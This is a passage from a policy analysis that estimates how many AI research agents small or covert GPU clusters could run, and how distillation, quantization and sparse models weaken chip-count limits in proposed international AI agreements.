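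These are small models with simulated rounding, and it isn't clear that the BF16 version is a stronger agent than the 4-bit one at all. One 4-bit version of the 4-billion model had a higher estimated success rate than the BF16 original, though the difference could be chance. A planner with 1.6 trillion parameters has much more to offer a 9-billion worker. None of these studies tested that pairing, so its benefit has to be an assumption. Suppose the reference model does 10% of the agents' work and the 9-billion student the rest. The fleet would need

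$$0.1 \times 715 + 0.9 \times 132 \approx 190 \text{ H200s}$$

before correction, compared with 132 for students alone. In the middle case, the planner would have to raise the share of successes kept from 40% to more than 48% to pay for itself. With 27-billion workers, it would only have to raise the share from 66.5% to about 70.5%. That seems achievable if the planner catches some mistakes before the workers build on them.

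Switching models within one transcript also uses chip time. One model can't use another's context memory, so the planner has to read the whole history the first time it takes over. If both models then keep their own context memory, an average agent takes up 2.7 GB, compared with 1.8 GB for the 27-billion-parameter student alone. Switching at task boundaries uses less chip time, because the planner writes a short brief, a worker carries it out in a fresh context, and the planner reads only the result. A very small fleet should probably not mix models, because the reference model needs seven H200s for its weights however rarely the workers call on it.

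### Common errors

Most bad estimates come from a few mistakes, which are easy to show with the same fleet:

- Dividing the 715 chips by the sparsity ratio of 33 gives 22 chips, but the measurement was of a sparse model, so the saving is already in the 715. Dividing by four for 4-bit weights repeats the same mistake and gives 179.
- Dividing by 33 is wrong even when the estimate starts from a dense model. Against an equally good dense model, the saving is about 8 to 13 times in arithmetic and less in memory reads.
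- Dividing by the ratio of total parameters gives 13 chips for the 27-billion student. That ratio of 59 applies to the memory for the weights. Applied together, the factors of 33, 4 and 59 would put 1,000 agents on a tenth of a chip.
- For a single agent the throughput count is one H200, but the reference model's weights alone need seven. Small fleets need the memory floor.
- Short benchmarks hide losses on long tasks. If a 27-billion student lost as much as the 3-bit Qwen3.8-27B did on long coding tasks, it would need about 625 H200s with free checks, instead of the 400 or so that the same model's mathematics score suggests.

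## What the estimates mean for limits on hidden clusters

Proposals to restrict AI research mostly restrict chips, because chips are the part of AI development that inspectors can count. A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI describes computing power as one of the most promising places to check what developers are doing, in part because advanced AI requires it. That holds for training a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips. But running agents on a finished model can take a dozen chips, or one, and existing proposals deal with this much less well.

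### Thresholds written for training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit both training runs and hardware. Training runs below $10^{22}$ operations would need no approval. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and the agreement would prohibit anything larger. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

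If an H100 sustains 989 trillion operations a second (half its peak 8-bit rate), 16 of them would take about a week to do $10^{22}$ operations and two years to do $10^{24}$. An unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could therefore do a prohibited training run only very slowly. The drafters chose conservative limits because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities.

Neither limit does much to restrict agents. The drafters estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train and gpt-oss-120b about $5 \times 10^{24}$, so the agreement would prohibit training either again. But gpt-oss-120b already exists, and at 4 bits its weights fit on a single H100. The drafters deliberately allow this because they want people to keep using current AI. They rely on a separate ban on the research itself, which is much harder to detect than a cluster.

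AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a different proposal, Plan A, through a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Chip companies would sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check compliance. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A*, most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records lead to the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips.

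The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the 200 million that exist at the start of 2029. These figures are modelling results, and *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a follow-up post on further research, lists covert projects as an area where the team's intuitions differed and a lot of uncertainty remains.

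Current public counts are far too rough to reveal a project of half a million chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates by two independent methods that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but its analysts are confident only to within an order of magnitude. Half a million chips would be 18% of that total, well within the margin of error. Plan A depends on inspectors and company records providing much more accurate counts.

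### Sixteen H100s

A cluster just inside the draft agreement's limit has 1,280 GB of memory. The reference model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, takes up about 920 GB in its published form, so the cluster can hold one copy, with about 360 GB to spare.

If each chip matched the measured rate of 1.4 agents per H200, 16 H100s would serve about 22 agents. But the H100 has a little over half the memory of an H200 and reads it about two-thirds as fast, so the number at the same level of tuning is probably nearer 15. A skilled operator could serve more. The 360 GB has room for the contexts of about 400 agents, and if the cluster reached 28% of its ceiling, as Nvidia's GB300 rack did, it would serve about 110. That estimate is optimistic because 16 H100s normally sit in two servers with a slow network between them. A range of 15 to 110 seems fair, though only the figure of 22 is based closely on a measurement.

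Small models raise the count. The table uses the same H200 baseline for all three models and gives every chip to the agents. The last column applies the middle-case assumptions from the combined estimate, in which the students keep 66.5% and 40% of the reference model's successes, and assumes that checking costs nothing:

| Model on 16 H100s | Copies that fit | Agents | Equivalent number of reference-model agents |
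|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 22 | 22 |
| 27-billion student | at least 16 | 41 | 27 |
| 9-billion student | at least 16 | 121 | 48 |

So the best case for distillation at this scale is roughly twice the useful work, on assumptions that nobody has tested for research.

The students also leave more chips free for experiments, which the table doesn't show. The reference model's weights take up 12 of the 16 chips, leaving four for experiments. With a small student, the operator could use eight chips for experiments and eight for agents, enough to serve about 20 agents on the 27-billion-parameter student or 60 on the 9-billion-parameter one.

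Even then, the agents would spend most of their time waiting. Scher estimates that the smaller innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each took around $10^{21}$ operations in total. Eight H100s need about a day and a half for that, so they could finish about 20 such projects a month. Twenty agents with one project each would keep them busy for the whole month. If the eight agent chips ran 60 agents on the 9-billion-parameter student, the other 40 would have nothing to do.

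Some research uses much smaller experiments, and more agents would help there. One run of the NanoGPT speedrun takes 0.19 H100-hours, so eight chips could do about 1,000 runs a day. But METR's agents had twice the draft agreement's limit for experiments on that task, and the best of them gained only about 1.5%.

### Half a million H100-equivalents

Plan A's covert project is about 30,000 times larger. The number of agents it could run depends heavily on which chips it has, because an H100-equivalent counts arithmetic and agents mostly need memory. The table assumes that the GB300 has the same 8-bit rate as the B200, about 2.3 H100-equivalents:

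| | H200s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 500,000 H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 220,000 |
| Agents, if every chip runs agents | 700,000 | 13 million |
| Agents, if experiments take 80% of the chips | 140,000 | 2.5 million |
| Power for the GPUs alone | 270 MW | about 200 MW |

The 80% is the middle of the range METR measured in its own runs. All agent counts use the reference model at the baseline rates, and the counts in the H200 column would rise with better tuning.

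Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people today have the skills to advance frontier AI. Even the smallest figure in the table is several times that. But an agent is not equivalent to one of those people when it can do the engineering for a paper and then fail to notice that the idea doesn't work.

With 400,000 H100-equivalents left for research, this project could run 50,000 experiments of eight chips each at the same time. It could also test ideas in large training runs. At perfect efficiency, one the size of DeepSeek-R1's would take under three hours, compared with eight years on the 16-chip cluster.

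Chip-saving techniques matter least here, because if experiments use 80% of the chips, even a student model that needed no chips would free only the other 20%. A weaker agent also wastes experiment time on ideas that a stronger one would have rejected, so an operator with this many chips has good reason to run the strongest model available, even if it needs more chips.

In the scenario, such a project falls behind because computing power drives progress and the project has only 0.25% of the world's total. About half of the declared chips do AI research, so open research has some 200 times as much computing power as the hidden project. That lead lasts only while open research continues. Under the draft agreement's halt, legal frontier research would stop, and half a million hidden chips would then be the largest research programme in the world.

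The large cluster is also easier for inspectors to find. Its GPUs draw as much power as a medium-sized power station supplies, so power records and satellite images can help to locate it. Sixteen H100s draw only about 9 kW. Scher regards clusters of around eight H100s as effectively undetectable, and knows of no mechanism that could reliably find all such clusters.

### What each technique does to a limit counted in chips

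Sparse mixture-of-experts models make the limit more effective. The measured 57.5 agents per GB300 came from a rack of 72 chips that share one copy of the model's experts. The draft agreement caps memory as well as arithmetic, so an unmonitored cluster could have at most four GB300s. Four can hold the 920 GB of weights, but each would have to read up to 230 GB per pass, instead of 13 GB on the rack. At 30 tokens a second per agent, the earlier method gives a ceiling of about 90 agents for all four chips, compared with 230 for four chips in the rack, and a real system would fall well short of that ceiling. An operator needs about ten times the permitted cluster before a sparse trillion-parameter model becomes efficient to run, and the agreement would register clusters of that size.

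**Quantization** weakens the limit modestly, mostly through newer chips. Seven B200s and 16 H100s count as equal under the draft agreement because they can do almost the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic. But a B200, unlike an H100, can also multiply in 4 bits. In SemiAnalysis' tests of GLM-5, a B200 with 4-bit weights delivered 4.4 times the tokens of an H200 with 8-bit weights. The B200 counts as only 2.3 H100-equivalents, so it produced about 1.9 times as many tokens per H100-equivalent. Many open models already come in 4 bits, so most of this gain has happened, and it won't repeat unless chipmakers add arithmetic in even fewer bits.

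**Distillation** weakens the limits most, because a small enough model doesn't need the chips they count. A 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B takes up 17 GB and fits on one consumer graphics card. Plan A covers data-centre chips but not consumer devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends that choice by arguing that many small chips are a poor substitute for one H100. This is right for training or running a large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly. It is much less convincing for agents that use a distilled 27-billion-parameter model, because each agent can run on its own card without communicating with the others. Scher makes the same distinction in passing, noting that detection is especially hard for "smaller models capable of running on consumer hardware".

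Training a student model also tends to stay under the training thresholds. He and colleagues spent 416 GPU-hours on offline distillation of a 9-billion-parameter model. If those were H100-hours at the rate used above, they come to about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, a seventh of the level at which monitoring would begin. Ordinary on-policy distillation of the larger GLM-4.5-Air took 2,808 GPU-hours, which on the same assumption is almost exactly $10^{22}$ operations, about the level at which monitoring would begin.

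These figures cover only the last stage of training, because each student began as a finished general-purpose model. Training such a model from scratch takes far more computation. Each training token takes about six operations per parameter, three times as many as generating a token, so training a 9-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens uses about $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which is inside the monitored band. A 27-billion-parameter model reaches the prohibited level at about 6 trillion tokens. The thresholds therefore restrict small models only for developers who don't already have one to start from.

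### Who has the teacher

A distilled model learns from a stronger "teacher" model, so how capable a hidden group's agents are depends on which teachers the group can use. An agreement would have to treat three levels of access to teachers separately.

A group that has the weights can run the teacher itself and use any of the methods described earlier, but running the reference model takes 12 H100s before the student's training begins. If the group uses a model through a company's service, it gets text, which is enough for training on recorded work, but the company can see the requests. If it uses published recordings, it doesn't need a teacher. The 16-chip cluster would take about four months to generate as many tokens as the teachers did for the recordings that Ahmad and colleagues released.

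*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that helps show how much this access is worth. The institute estimated that a roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead by distilling American models. This estimate is second-hand and describes large companies with many chips of their own, so it should not be read as the gain that a small hidden group could expect. It does suggest that teacher access can make up for a large shortage of computing power.

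None of the distilled agents in the earlier comparisons matched its teacher, so the best available teacher is roughly the limit on what a hidden group can get from distillation alone. If developers stopped releasing weights and recordings on the day an agreement began, that limit would stay at the level of the best open models of that day, so the timing of an agreement matters a lot. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 are already public, and an agreement could not undo their release.

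### Agents, experiments and the missing judgement

The main objection to worrying about small clusters is that a shortage of agents was never what limited AI research. The many innovations that came out of small experiments seem to favour small clusters, but engineers at the large companies say that many ideas that do well in small experiments stop working at scale. A group with 16 chips could generate hundreds of promising ideas and be unable to tell which ones would help a frontier model. To find out, it would need a bigger cluster, which would be easier to detect.

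How much this protects an agreement is disputed. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic predicted that researchers would eventually find a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case limits on large clusters would not prevent it. Another commenter replied that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gave no source. Scher leaves the question open because previous studies disagree about how severe the bottleneck is.

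The objection is strongest against pretraining research and weakest where small experiments give reliable answers, as METR expects for much of the work on post-training and on running models efficiently. Distillation and quantization are work of that kind. This is a problem for a limit counted in chips, because some of the research that is easiest to do on a few chips reduces the number of chips needed.

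Weak agents would also limit a hidden group. It would mostly have to run open models, which scored well below the best closed model in Zhou and colleagues' tests, and even a leading closed model failed on open-ended questions. Forty agents that can optimize a metric but can't tell which problems are worth solving may do little more than save their owners some engineering time. This could change quickly, because each open release improves the agents that a given number of chips can run, while the limit in the agreement stays fixed until it is renegotiated.

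### Revising the limits

The agreement's drafters expect to change its numbers. Better algorithms and data make a model trained with a fixed amount of computing more capable every year, so a threshold that is safe today will be too high later. The same is true for running models. To hold a cluster running 9-billion-parameter students to the 22 agents that 16 H100s could run on the reference model, the limit would have to fall to three H100s, or under $100,000 worth of hardware. Far more universities and small companies own three H100s than own 16. Inspectors would have to register them all and would still miss anyone who uses consumer cards.

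Tightening the memory limit to 900 GB would prevent a cluster from holding the reference model's weights in their published form, which a cap on arithmetic can't do. But a skilled operator might compress the model to 2.5 bits per weight, which takes about 535 GB. A memory cap also couldn't block a 15 GB student model without restricting ordinary computers.

In the same discussion, the proponent of one variant of Plan A describes a regime that would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithmic research continue at a slower pace, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Chip-saving techniques would keep improving under that regime, so each hidden chip would do more every year. The published version of Plan A instead holds back algorithms and lets the number of chips grow, so more hardware would be ready to use if the deal collapsed.

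### Restricting models and checking declared chips

Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms includes several that apply to models instead of hardware: preventing the development of AI systems that can do AI research, preventing the spread of those that exist, and controlling algorithms and data in the same way. Scher notes that these are not verification in the usual sense, because they make a violation less likely without showing whether one has happened. But they are probably the most useful measures on the list for a small student model on common hardware, because keeping one set of weights inside a few companies is easier than finding every machine that could run it.

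Other mechanisms apply to declared chips, which governments know about. Inspectors could restrict these chips to approved models, read the models' output for signs of forbidden research, or review training code. The draft agreement's first check is whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one. A fleet of research agents would pass because it only runs a model, so inspectors would have to look at the content, which raises problems of privacy and trade secrets.

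Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload on their chips, recording its GPU-hours, model, user and type of work. Their categories separate a company's internal use of a model from service to customers, which is the distinction that matters for research agents. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power without restraint and 20% with it. They argue that the basic logs would not hold up against deliberate cheating, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

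If the 6% error applied to all 200 million H100-equivalents in the Plan A scenario, it would come to 12 million, or 24 times the 500,000 in the covert project. On those figures, research agents hidden among the legitimate work of declared data centres are a bigger concern for an agreement than secret data centres. The comparison is crude, because the 6% is a bound on misreporting under pressure and the 500,000 is a guess at what a state would manage to divert. Big sparse models are also cheapest to run in large declared data centres, where the agents would look like any other customers.

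These tools don't exist in a usable form yet. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again. Hardware that runs only approved models would also help, since governments could then permit ordinary use of AI without judging every request.

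In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest defining thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, then giving companies incentives to move resources away from the most dangerous work once they cross one. They also want the government to pay for verification technology now, though they are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm. The thresholds would measure what agents can do instead of counting chips, so they would not go out of date when somebody distils a better student model. But they rely on companies reporting their results, which a hidden group would not do.

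For those groups, Scher's highest-priority measure against covert projects is to protect and pay whistleblowers, as a US securities programme has done, paying out more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence work, interviews and searches come next. Automation weakens these measures too, since a project that needs 20 engineers to look after its agents has fewer potential informants than one with 500 researchers. Scher also suggests short-notice inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which member states have no right to refuse, though no state has ever requested one.
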